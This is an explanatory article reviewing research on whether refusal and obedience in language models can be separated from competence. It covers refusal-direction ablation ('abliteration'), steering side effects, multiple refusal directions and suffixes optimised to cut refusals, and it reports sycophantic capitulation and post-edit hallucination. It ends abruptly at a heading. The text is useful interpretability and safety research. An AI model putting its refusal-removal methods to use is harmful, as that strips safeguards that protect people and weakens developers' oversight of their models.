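# Can obedience and refusal be separated from competence inside language models?

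## What separability means and how it is tested

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers turn it into an assistant with further training, which gives it dispositions to carry out requests, decline some of them, and let certain people's instructions override others'. Separability is how much such a disposition can change without changing the model's competence. Competence is what the model is able to do, whether or not it does it when asked. Researchers usually measure it as accuracy on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers.

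If refusal can be cleanly separated from competence, people can remove a model's refusals and keep its other abilities. Some users want this, while developers who publish a model's weights may hope it is impossible. Separability also matters for corrigibility, an AI system's disposition to accept correction or shutdown, because a disposition that one small edit can delete is a weak safeguard.

### The machinery

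Training has two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. A base model contains a great deal of knowledge, but it may well respond to a question with more questions, because in a list one question follows another. Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn the base model into a useful chat model, mostly further training on instructions paired with good responses and on judgements about which of two responses is better.

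Nearly all current chat models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. Each token has a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes the residual stream as a shared communication channel that, at any depth, equals the token's starting vector plus the sum of everything the layers have added so far. In small models the vector has one or two thousand entries. The architecture doesn't give individual entries their own meanings, so a concept can lie along any direction, meaning any fixed combination of entries. The idea that concepts do lie along directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation with known counterexamples, which seems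 right.

Researchers usually find a direction by running the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, averaging the residual stream over each set, and subtracting one average from the other. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions per model and found a direction that controls refusal. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's internal activity. Steering means adding some multiple of a direction to that activity while the model runs. Directional ablation sets the activity along a direction to zero.

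### Obeying, refusing and deferring

A chat model that refuses a user's request for working malware disobeys the user but does what its developer trained it to do. The term "obedience" is therefore ambiguous unless one specifies whose instructions are meant. An edit that suppresses such refusals makes the model more obedient to the user and less obedient to the developer.

Deference is broader than obedience. A model defers when it lets someone else's instruction or claim settle what it does or says, so it can defer even when nobody has given an order. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, asked two small chat models trivia questions and met each answer with scripted pushback, such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" After a correct first answer, Qwen2.5-1.5B switched to a wrong one in 41.8% of episodes and Llama-3.2-1B in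 43.1%. The same pushback led the models to correct an initially wrong answer only about 13% of the time. Ignorance is a poor explanation for the switches to wrong answers, because the models had given the right answer one turn earlier. Such switches are called sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's claim that the model would otherwise reject.

### Four senses of separability

Someone who calls a disposition separable from competence could mean any of these:

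- Behavioural separability: the disposition and the competence vary independently across models.
- Readable separability: a probe finds the disposition in the model's internal activity.
- Removable separability: taking the disposition out leaves competence intact.
- Installable separability: training the disposition in costs no competence.

It is tempting to slide from one to another, and the experiments below are mostly useful as obstacles to doing so.

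The behavioural sense is the easiest to observe. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, gave five sizes of Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight chat models, the same inputs under two instructions. One asked for the normal task, and the other asked the model to do something that conflicted with it, such as choose a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment or return twice the correct number. They took the items each model got right under the normal instruction and measured its failure rate, which is how often it still gave the normal answer under the conflicting one. On a collection of short informal texts, the smallest model (0.8 billion parameters) and the largest (27 billion) were nearly the same at classifying sentiment, with 88.1% and 90.2% correct, but the failure rate fell from 95.7% for the smallest to 2.7% for the largest.

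So two models can be about equally good at a task but differ greatly in whether they will depart from it when asked. Accuracy and compliance are only partly independent, though, because both rose with model size on most of the other datasets. The exceptions were confined to particular datasets, such as the arithmetic set MultiArith, where the 27-billion-parameter model was the most accurate but ignored the doubling instruction more often than the 9-billion-parameter model (17.7% against 5.2%).

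None of this reveals what is inside any one model. Two networks might differ in compliance because of small differences spread through all their weights, which a probe could not pick out. A disposition can therefore be obvious in behaviour and still be missed by the standard search, as Aamir and Bin Adil found. Their models gave way constantly, so they looked for a direction that distinguished episodes in which a model was about to give way from those in which it held firm. They scored candidates by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. On questions not used to fit the direction, the best scores were 0.582 and 0.548, well below the 0.70 they had set in advance as the threshold for a usable direction. The same procedure scored 1.000 at detecting whether pushback was present at all, which shows that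 it could find a signal. The result covers only linear directions at one position in the text, in two models of under two billion parameters each, and a signal may exist elsewhere.

Finding a signal for a disposition does not mean the disposition can be removed, because a probe may pick up information that later layers never use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) took a probe for truthfulness in the chat model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and broke the model's activity into thousands of component features. They deleted small groups of features and counted how often the model's True/False answer flipped. Deleting features that ranked high for both the probe and the model's own output flipped 13 to 27% of answers, depending on how many were deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe changed the probe's reading but flipped just 6% of answers,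 compared with 1% for random features.

Removal without reading is possible too. Isaac and Gervais (2026), in *Ablating Safety*, fine-tuned three small Qwen2.5 chat models on authorised cybersecurity tasks, using a method called LoRA that trains a small add-on to the weights. Refusals of legitimate security requests went from 17% to zero, and the score on general tasks rose from 0.74 to 0.83. This arm of the experiment never had to locate refusal anywhere. (The general tasks numbered only twenty, so the rise deserves little weight. The absence of a fall is the more interesting part.)

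Removing a disposition and installing it need separate tests for a different reason, which is that their baselines differ. An ablation experiment compares a chat model with the same model after the disposition is removed, so any competence lost in post-training is already missing from the baseline. If learning to refuse made the model worse at chemistry, removing refusal may leave it just as bad at chemistry, and the experiment will show no loss of competence. Training could also install a disposition without reducing competence by using components that do other useful work, in which case removing the disposition would damage that work. Measuring the effect of installation requires comparing models trained with and without the disposition.

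A disposition could also be removable in every model yet fail the behavioural test, because developers who train for that disposition also train for competence. The four senses of separability are logically independent, so evidence for one should not be counted as evidence for another.

Most discussions of separability overlook a stricter standard, the double dissociation, which neuroscientists use to show that two functions rely on separate machinery. Damage in one place must impair the first function and spare the second, and damage in another place must do the reverse. Removing refusal while sparing competence meets only half of this standard, and it could also happen if the two were entangled and refusal were more fragile. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, applied the full test to small recurrent networks trained on cognitive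 tasks. In one type of network, sorting individual neurons by task gave a dissociation score of 0.00. Rotating the axes, so that the cuts fell along directions instead of neurons, raised the score to 0.37, and a more flexible linear transformation raised it to 0.47. Failing to find "refusal neurons" in a model would therefore be weak evidence that refusal can't be separated from competence.

### What projection removes

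Directional ablation is a projection. Write h for the residual stream at some token and r for the direction to remove, scaled to length 1. The edited vector is

h' = h − r(r·h).

The dot product r·h measures how much of h points along r. Multiplying by r turns that amount into a vector, and the subtraction removes that vector from h.

A two-dimensional example shows how the edit can disrupt a skill. Let h = (3, 4) and r = (1, 0). Then r·h = 3 and h' = (0, 4). If a later part of the network performs a skill by reading the vector along (0, 1), it reads 4 both before and after the edit. If it reads along (0.6, 0.8) instead, the value falls from 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5 to 0.8 × 4 = 3.2.

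In general, a skill that reads along a unit direction s loses (s·r)(r·h). The first factor is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so a skill at right angles to r loses nothing, and the loss grows as the directions get closer. The second factor, which is easier to overlook, is how strongly the current input expresses r. If h had been (0, 4), even the badly placed skill would have lost nothing. A benchmark made up of such inputs would show no loss at any angle.

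Isaac and Gervais add a strength setting α to the formula, giving h' = h − αr(r·h). At α = 0.5, the toy vector becomes (1.5, 4) and the reading for the second skill is 4.1. At α = 2, the edit overshoots to (−3, 4) and the reading drops to 1.4. When they varied α between 0 and 2 on a real model, stronger projection did not reliably make the model more useful.

Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports cosines of about 0 ± 0.02 between random directions and one that governs whether the model Qwen3-4B abstains from answering. At a cosine of 0.02, the toy skill would lose 0.06 instead of 1.8. But learned directions are not random, and training may well place related ones close together. Networks also appear to store more features than they have dimensions, a hypothesis known as superposition.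 If so, the features cannot all be perpendicular.

The toy case also has the skill read directly from the edited vector, whereas in a real model many further layers transform the edit before it reaches the output. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering each of about fifty behaviours changed a set of 67, in three open-weight models. The cosine between two steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best refinement they tried reached 23%. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The angle between two directions is the same whichever one is steered, so it could not have predicted both effects. The study tested steering rather than ablation, but in both cases the damage from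 an edit has to be measured, because geometry can only explain why it might occur.

### What a fair test needs

The basic control is to repeat the edit with a random direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) provides an example of a good result. Removing a direction associated with an unwanted response mode from all 80 layers of a model reduced the unwanted responses from 21 to 9 in one run of fifty completions and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction instead left them at 19 and 23. The random edit changed the wording of more than four in five completions, so it did affect the model, but it had little effect on the unwanted behaviour.

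In experiments by Isaac and Gervais, projecting out the refusal direction lowered refusals of legitimate security requests from 17% to 11%, but so did projecting out a random direction. That measure alone therefore did not distinguish the refusal direction from a random one. The two edits differed on harmful requests outside the permitted scope, where apparently unsafe compliance stayed at 10% under the random edit and rose to 47% under the real one.

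Steering along random directions can also do harm, and the amount depends on the method. Ong and colleagues found that it moved behaviour scores by about 0.007 on a four-point scale. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), steering along random directions with the mathematics benchmark GSM8K as the target cut average accuracy over eleven tasks by roughly 9 to 13 points. A control is therefore useful only if it matches the real edit in method and strength. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced an older procedure that includes such a control. It removes a property from the model's activity and measures how behaviour changes. According to *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), the steps are to check that the model contains the information, that removing it lowers performance, that the drop exceeds the one from deleting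 an equal amount of random information, and that putting the information back restores performance. Even then, as Barez and colleagues point out, an unchanged score does not prove that the model didn't use what was removed, because a redundant copy may have taken its place.

The competence benchmarks must be able to detect damage, and multiple-choice tests can miss it. Farajidizaji and Raina scored theirs by comparing the model's preferences among the letters A to D and ignoring every other token, which makes an invalid answer impossible. That suited their purpose, but an edited model scored this way could get full marks even if it could no longer write a paragraph. Tests that require long written answers or working code are harder to pass by accident. Refusals also affect scores. A model that declines a question scores zero on it whatever it knows, so suppressing refusal can look like a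 gain in ability. Isaac and Gervais therefore count attempts and successes separately, and if refusals drop but successes don't change, they accept only the claim that refusal was reduced.

An edit can also change behaviours it was supposed to leave alone. Ong and colleagues found significant side effects in 33 to 50% of the behaviour pairs they tested, or about 22 to 33 for each behaviour steered. *SteeringSafety* (2025) reports that suppressing refusal made sycophancy worse and shifted nearly every other property it measured. The only exception was GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions. An experimenter who checked only GPQA would have concluded that the edit had no side effects. The edit may indeed have left competence intact, but it changed the model in ways that users would notice.

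### Understanding an instruction and acting on it

All of this assumes that competence can be distinguished from disposition, which for instructions means distinguishing understanding from acting. Working out what "report the opposite sentiment" asks for is a skill, like parsing any other sentence. Whether the model then does it depends on its dispositions, so a model could understand an instruction and not follow it, just as a person can understand an order and ignore it.

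Obedience and competence are hard to separate in a language model because the evidence for both is the same output. For example, the small Qwen models that kept reporting the true sentiment when told to reverse it may have registered the instruction but given their habitual answer, or they may never have parsed it. It is also plausible that they understood the request but couldn't carry it out silently. The scoring looked only at the first token of the reply, and step-by-step reasoning was switched off, so a model had to judge the sentiment and reverse it before writing anything. Being unable to do that would be a failure of competence, but the failure rate counts it as a failure to follow instructions. Farajidizaji and Raina state that their metrics show when models fail but not why.

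Rewording an instruction can partly distinguish inability from disobedience. On a set of sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model ignored the instruction 57% of the time on average, but the standard deviation across three phrasings of the same request was 47 percentage points. The model must have complied fairly reliably with at least one phrasing, so it was able to reverse a label. It is unclear whether it misunderstood the other phrasings or understood them and still didn't comply.

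One could ask the model to restate the instruction before carrying it out, and count only the cases in which it does so correctly. That helps, but restating on request also requires compliance. Competence benchmarks have the same problem because they too consist of instructions, such as to answer a question, choose a letter or write a function. A chat model that had lost all tendency to follow instructions would do badly on all of them, and the scores alone could not distinguish it from a model that had lost its knowledge.

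## The refusal direction in thirteen chat models

The debate over separating refusal from competence began with a study by Arditi and colleagues, published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. They first tried to trace refusal through individual neurons and attention heads, which move information between tokens. In a preview post that April, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they wrote that this gave them a rough outline of a circuit but little insight. They then looked for a direction instead. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, didn't think the result was a big deal at the time. He later said that about 5,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face had "abliterated" in their names. These are open-weight models that someone has edited so that they no longer express a refusal direction.

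Arditi and colleagues studied thirteen open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. In each model they subtracted the mean activity on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones, which cancels what the two sets share, such as being instructions in English. Different layers give different candidates for the refusal direction, so they compared them on further prompts and kept one per model.

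They then ablated the direction while the models answered 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten kinds of misuse. Refusals fell steeply in all thirteen models. In a second experiment, they added the direction while the models read harmless instructions, and the models started refusing those. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list five books about machine learning on the grounds that doing so would be unethical.

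### Why it takes both experiments

A probe could have shown only that harmful and harmless prompts look different inside the model, as expected. Ablation shows that refusals depend on that difference. But ablation alone doesn't rule out that the edit stopped refusals by damaging the model so badly that it wrote gibberish. The second experiment makes that unlikely, because damage would hardly cause a model to write a fluent moral objection to a reading list.

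Addition alone has the opposite weakness, because adding enough of the direction might force refusals through a mechanism the model never uses by itself. Ablation helps here because it stops the model's ordinary refusals. It also helps that Arditi and colleagues added only about as much of the direction as harmful prompts normally produce.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses logic gates to show that a signal can pass either test and fail the other. Suppose a model refuses only when two internal signals, A and B, are both present. Removing A stops the refusal, but adding A on a harmless prompt does nothing, because B is missing. If either signal is enough on its own, adding A causes a refusal, but removing A on a harmful prompt changes nothing, because B is still there. A signal that passes both tests fits neither arrangement, at least on the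 prompts tested.

The preview post has a further piece of evidence that is easy to miss. There the authors chose each direction purely for how well its removal stopped refusals, without checking whether adding it would cause any, and adding it worked anyway. A hypothesis earns more credit from a success that nobody selected for. (For the paper they also required candidates to induce refusal, so its second experiment is a weaker test.)

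Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as their worked example in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. By their standard, such interventions show that changing the activity at this point changes refusal under the tested conditions. They don't show that this is the model's only refusal mechanism, or that the effect would carry over to new jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Joshi and colleagues call what steering finds a "control handle". That seems to describe the refusal direction better than the title of the refusal-direction paper, which suggests that refusal has no other mechanism.

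A direction can pass both tests even if the unmodified model doesn't use it. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) cites an earlier demonstration of this, and a toy model shows how it can happen. The toy model's state is three numbers, (a, b, c), and it refuses whenever a + 4c exceeds 0.5. Harmful prompts produce (1, 1, 0) and harmless ones (0, 0, 0), so in normal use c is always zero and only a determines whether the model refuses. The direction (0, 1, 1)/√2 mixes b and c. Ablating it turns (1, 1, 0) into (1, 0.5, −0.5), so a + 4c is −1 and the model no longer refuses. Adding the amount found on harmful prompts to (0, 0, 0) gives (0, 0.5, 0.5), so a + 4c is 2 and the model refuses.

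This illusion probably doesn't affect the refusal direction, because the direction is a difference between averages, and a number that never varies contributes nothing to that difference. In the toy model the difference is (1, 1, 0), which leaves out c but includes b. b tracks harm and has no effect on refusal, and neither experiment can distinguish b from a. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an intervention can establish that a component matters without identifying what it computes.

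### The competence scores

To measure competence, Arditi and colleagues compared each original model with a version whose weights could no longer express the refusal direction. Llama-3 70B fell from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test spanning 57 subjects, and from 91.2 to 90.8 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the 0.4-point drop is about five questions. Llama-2 70B gained 1.5 points on GSM8K, which gives some idea of the noise.

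The modified models' scores stayed within the 99% confidence intervals of the original models' scores, except in two of the thirteen models, Qwen 7B and Yi 34B. With dozens of comparisons, one or two results could easily fall outside by chance. But each modified model answered the same questions as its original, which should make chance differences smaller than those intervals allow for, so a small real loss in these two is plausible. The intervals are also wide enough to miss small losses. For Llama-3 70B on GSM8K, the interval is about two points either way, so a real one-point loss would have gone unnoticed.

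The good result is partly due to how the authors chose the direction. They rejected candidates that changed a model's output on harmless prompts too much. That is reasonable for what they call an existence proof, but the scores therefore describe a direction selected partly for doing little harm, and other directions that suppress refusal may do more harm.

Arditi and colleagues also ran the benchmarks without the chat template, the markers that normally frame a user's turn. The refusal direction may be only weakly present when a model processes a bare exam question, so the scores might understate the effect on an ordinary conversation. None of the benchmarks required long writing or sustained dialogue. Arditi and colleagues concede that coherence in a chat model is hard to measure and that each of their metrics is flawed. Later researchers have measured the damage more widely.

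### Why TruthfulQA fell

On one benchmark, TruthfulQA, the largest model in each of the five families scored lower after the edit. The drops ranged from 1.0 points for Llama-2 70B to 3.5 for Yi 34B. The benchmark has only 817 questions, so any single drop could be due to chance. But if rises and drops were equally likely, all five scores would drop only about one time in 32.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. If a model does worse on these questions, it has lost competence only if it no longer knows, for example, that broken mirrors don't bring bad luck. It might still know this but have become more likely to repeat the superstition.

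One argument for the second explanation comes from how truthfulness is scored. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would score as perfectly truthful. If an edit makes a model less likely to decline, the model will answer more questions and get some wrong, which will lower its score even if the edit removed no knowledge.

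This argument is about written answers, and the edited models didn't write any for TruthfulQA. Arditi and colleagues followed the settings of a public leaderboard that scores a multiple-choice version of the test, as users worked out in paopao0226's thread *what kind of task does TruthfulQA eval*. The scorer takes the probability that the model assigns to each reference answer and reports the true answers' share of the total.

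A disposition could still change that share. Some of the true reference answers are evasive, such as "I have no comment", and true answers are also more often denials. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) found that 25% of true answers open with a negation, against 6% of false ones. A simple classifier given six surface features of this kind, without the questions, told true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time. If losing the refusal direction makes a model less ready to begin with "No", its score would fall without any change in what it knows. Arditi and colleagues didn't test this conjecture, but a small effect would be enough to lower the score by one to three points.

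A better-known flaw in the benchmark matters less here. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could in theory score 79.6% on a multiple-choice version without seeing the questions, partly by picking the odd answer out. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, explains that such tricks are possible when a model sees all the options at once. When each answer is scored separately, the model can't compare them.

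Arditi and colleagues suggest, more simply, that the TruthfulQA questions are close to what models learn to refuse, since they cover conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation. A general loss of ability doesn't fit the other scores well. It would probably lower TruthfulQA, since *Safetywashing* (2024) found a correlation of 0.81 between multiple-choice TruthfulQA and general capability across chat models, but it should have lowered MMLU too.

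*The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) reports a narrower loss that is harder to dismiss: suppressing refusal-related information reduces truthfulness and increases hallucination. This would make sense if refusal and truthfulness share some internal mechanisms, though they may not share many. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes probes that separate a Llama model's correct answers from its wrong answers and refusals. On one set of factual questions, the probe beat the best prediction from the prompt's text by 24.9 percentage points. Removing the refusals from the data reduced that lead to 20.8 points, so they accounted for about 17% of it. The rest came from telling right answers from wrong ones on questions the model had attempted.

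A change of disposition seems more likely than lost knowledge to have caused most of the fall. One could test this by rescoring the edited models on the 476 question pairs that Namjoo and colleagues kept after removing those with the most telling surface cues. If the fall disappeared on those pairs, the models had probably changed how they answer, but if it remained, lost knowledge would become a more serious possibility.

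### Refusals that survived the edit

A reply counted as a refusal only if it contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", so refusals in unusual words and nonsense replies both counted as compliance. The researchers therefore also used a second model, Llama Guard 2, to classify each reply as safe or unsafe, and this measure also showed a large change. Neither measure shows whether the replies were competent.

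Llama-2's results depended heavily on its default system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation that tells the model at some length to avoid harmful content. On HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, the edited Llama-2 7B complied about 80% of the time without this prompt and about 23% of the time with it. The Qwen models, whose default system prompt only describes a helpful assistant, showed no comparable gap.

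So Llama-2 could refuse without the refusal direction. A natural interpretation is that the edit removed the model's own tendency to refuse but left intact its tendency to follow an instruction to refuse. This resembles the case in which either of two signals is enough, with the second present only when someone writes it into the prompt. The edited model still followed explicit instructions from its developer, so the edit didn't remove obedience in general.

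It is unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues call it the refusal direction for convenience, but they allow in their post that it may represent "harm", "danger" or something people couldn't interpret. Their method can't settle this, because the harmful instructions differ from the harmless ones both in being harmful and in drawing refusals. Gemma's objection to the book list doesn't settle it either, because the model both declined and gave a moral reason. They also found that the direction separates harmful from harmless instructions in base models, which suggests that post-training attaches refusal to a distinction that pretraining has already produced. Later work reports several refusal directions, as in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), and a judgement of harm that is separate from refusal.

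The result is good evidence for removable separability on these benchmarks and for open models from 2023 and 2024. The authors warn that it may not generalise to larger or proprietary models. Readable separability is also easy to show. *RepBench* (2026) repeated the original protocol on Llama-3 8B, and a refusal probe reached AUROCs of 1.0000 and 0.9987 on two test sets. These comparisons don't show whether developers can install refusal without reducing competence, because they all start from finished chat models.

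## Several kinds of refusal and a separate judgement of harm

Arditi and colleagues removed refusal from thirteen models without settling what the direction they removed represents. If it represents the model's judgement that a request is harmful, and not only the decision to decline, then the edit takes away some competence as well as a disposition, because recognising a dangerous request is a skill. MMLU and GSM8K barely test that skill. The number of kinds of refusal also matters, because chat models decline requests for reasons other than danger, such as when a user asks who wrote a novel that doesn't exist.

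### Eleven categories

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues compared eleven categories of refusal in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some categories concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes. Others cover requests that are incomplete, that need an ability the model lacks, or that treat the model as a person. The researchers computed each category's direction in the usual way, from 32 prompts that called for refusal and 32 benign ones. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were close to perpendicular.

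Steering along almost any of these directions had the same effect, making the models refuse more prompts, both harmful and benign. The test set contained 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts, chosen so that the unedited model refused half of each. With the hate speech direction added, Gemma refused all 200. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, it refused all the harmful prompts and 97% of the benign ones. Refusal rates this high would hide most differences between directions, so a case with a weaker effect is more informative. Llama-3-8B, steered along the direction for incomplete requests, refused 65% of harmful prompts and 70% of benign ones, so the steering still didn't single out the prompts that deserved refusal.

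The directions did change how the models refused. For example, steering with the incomplete-request direction produced short expressions of confusion, and the directions for treating the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human.

Removing directions produced larger differences. In Gemma, removing a single category's direction turned at most 4% of refusals into answers for ten of the eleven categories, and 14% for the other. Removing one direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories turned 81% into answers.

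A simple calculation may explain why the mixture works better. Suppose each category's direction combines a shared part with a separate part, and the separate parts are perpendicular to the shared part and to each other. If any two categories' directions have a cosine of 0.5, each has a cosine of √0.5, or about 0.71, with the shared part. Ablating one direction then removes half (0.71 squared) of any activity along the shared part. Averaging eleven directions keeps the shared part and shrinks the rest by a factor of √11. This raises the cosine to about 0.96, so ablating the average removes about 92%. The calculation is too simple to be a full explanation, because the effectiveness of single directions in Qwen-7B ranged from 1% to 74%.

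Joad and colleagues looked for the shared part with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild the residual stream as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Since few entries are active on any one input, people can often guess what an entry represents from the inputs that activate it. They ranked entries by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered benign ones. A small core of entries ranked highly across the categories, while many others appeared in only one or a few, such as entries linked to legal disclaimers. Steering along the average of a category's top ten entries also raised refusals, much more than steering with random entries did. So the categories seem to share some of their mechanism, but not all of it.

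### Ignorance and ambiguity

Published results disagree on how similar refusing because an answer would be dangerous is to declining because the model doesn't know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. In each set, one prompt asks about something fictional or otherwise unknowable, one asks for something unsafe, and each has a near-copy that the model should answer. Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. *Two Refusals or One?* (Aaliyan, 2026) reports a mean cosine similarity of 0.049 in Llama-3.1-8B.

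Both studies included Gemma-2-9B and got 0.71 and 0.12, so the choice of model can't explain the difference. The prompts may explain more. Son and colleagues drew both kinds of prompt from the same topics, which include access to personal data and cybersecurity abuse. One of their templates asks how to find someone's phone number. If the person is fictional, the model can't know the number, but the request still resembles an invasion of privacy. The "ignorance" direction may therefore contain some safety refusal. That would fit their finding that probes trained on safety refusals were 80 to 86% accurate on ignorance, while probes trained on ignorance were only 58 to 63% accurate on safety (guessing gives 50%).

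In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa wrote questions about unknown things by swapping fictional names into ordinary trivia questions. They added ambiguity as a third reason to abstain, with questions such as when the film *Casino Royale* came out, which has no single answer because more than one film has that title. In Qwen3-4B, the cosine was 0.19 between the ignorance and safety directions, 0.16 between ambiguity and ignorance, and 0.09 between ambiguity and safety. These are low, but well above the 0.02 or so expected of random directions.

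Even a small overlap may matter when someone edits the model. Subtracting the safety direction also made Qwen3-4B abstain less on questions it couldn't answer. Asked who plays Susie Trenton, a made-up character, in the film *When We First Met*, the unedited model reasoned that it didn't recall her. After the edit it called her a main character and named an actress who doesn't exist. This looks like the change of disposition that might explain the fall on TruthfulQA, since the model had no answer to lose. But knowing the limits of one's knowledge is a skill as well, and the edit changed the model's reasoning about the character, not just its willingness to reply. (It is only one example, and the systematic scoring recorded whether the model abstained but not whether its answers were true.)

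Aaliyan didn't find the same side effect. Ablating the safety direction in Llama-3.1-8B cut safety refusals from 98% to 16%, while abstention due to ignorance went from 82% to 88%, a change within the noise. The difference in methods could explain this, because subtracting a fixed amount, unlike ablation, can push the activity along a direction well below zero, into a range the model may never normally use.

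### Refusing on instruction

A model may also refuse because someone told it to, in which case refusing is a form of obedience. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, compared this kind of refusal with safety refusals. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions that reliably induces the behaviour when added and suppresses it when removed, with little further gain from using more. For safety refusals in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, it was one. Different extraction methods gave distinct directions that worked about equally well.

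They then told the models to refuse every request, including harmless ones such as explaining how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Ablating the safety direction did little to stop these refusals. Ablating up to five directions extracted from refusals of harmless requests didn't work either. Llama kept refusing, and Qwen's replies became much less coherent.

This partly agrees with the earlier evidence that an edited Llama-2 still followed a system prompt against harmful content. When Wang and colleagues told the models to refuse only harmful requests, ablating the safety direction still suppressed refusal. Perhaps the edited models could no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. But the blanket instruction was also longer and more forceful, so the experiment doesn't isolate this explanation.

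Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal outside safety contexts has a richer geometry. But their comparison is uneven, because they extracted the safety directions from prompts, before the model had replied, and the general ones from the last token of finished replies. A direction that marks a refusal already written doesn't necessarily control whether the model writes one. The failure of these five directions also doesn't show that any other five would fail.

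### One direction or many

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started from a random direction and repeatedly adjusted it so that ablating it would make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones, and adding it would make the model refuse harmless requests.

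They extended the search to cones. A cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular directions with non-negative weights. It excludes negative weights because subtracting a refusal direction suppresses refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 models. As the number of dimensions grew, more of the directions sampled from a cone worked badly, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

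Perpendicular directions can still interfere with each other in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore propose a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions pass if ablating either one does not change the cosine between the model's activity and the other direction at any layer. They trained several directions to meet this condition as closely as possible, and ablating any one of them suppressed refusals more than ablating a random direction did. Each additional direction was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four together suppressed refusals better than ablating the usual averaged direction.

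A toy model shows how all this can be true alongside the original finding. The model has two independent signals, a and b, and refuses whenever a + b exceeds 1.2. Harmful prompts set both signals to 1, and harmless prompts set both to 0.

- Ablating a on a harmful prompt leaves a sum of 1, so the model answers. Ablating b does the same.
- The difference between the averages is (1, 1), which has length 1.41. Adding that much of a alone to a harmless prompt gives a sum of 1.41, so the model refuses, and again b does the same.
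- Every non-negative mixture of a and b also passes both tests, so together they span a two-dimensional cone.

Averaging the prompts in this model gives the direction (1, 1)/√2, and editing that one direction is enough to control refusal. A further search would find many other directions that would also work. These results conflict only if "mediated by a single direction" means that no other direction mediates refusal, and that stronger claim now looks false.

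Optimisation is more likely than averaging to find directions that the unedited model never uses. To address this, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised nonsense suffixes for harmful prompts, partly to reduce activity along one of the independent directions. The suffixes did reduce it, so text can affect the direction, and the model complied 36% of the time. But the optimisation also rewarded compliance directly, so the result doesn't show that ordinary refusals depend on the direction.

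Adding and removing directions lead to different conclusions about whether one direction serves every kind of refusal. Adding almost any of the eleven category directions makes a model refuse almost anything, but removing the safety direction leaves many refusals of other kinds in place. Both results would be expected if several causes of refusal feed into a shared mechanism later in the model, since any one cause could trigger it and blocking one would leave the others active.

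Comparison with the optimised directions also shows that the averaged direction contains more than refusal. In Qwen2.5-14B, ablating the averaged direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 70.8 to 63.4. Ablating the optimised direction suppressed refusals about as well but lowered the score only to 67.9, so more than half of the loss was avoidable.

### Judging harm without refusing

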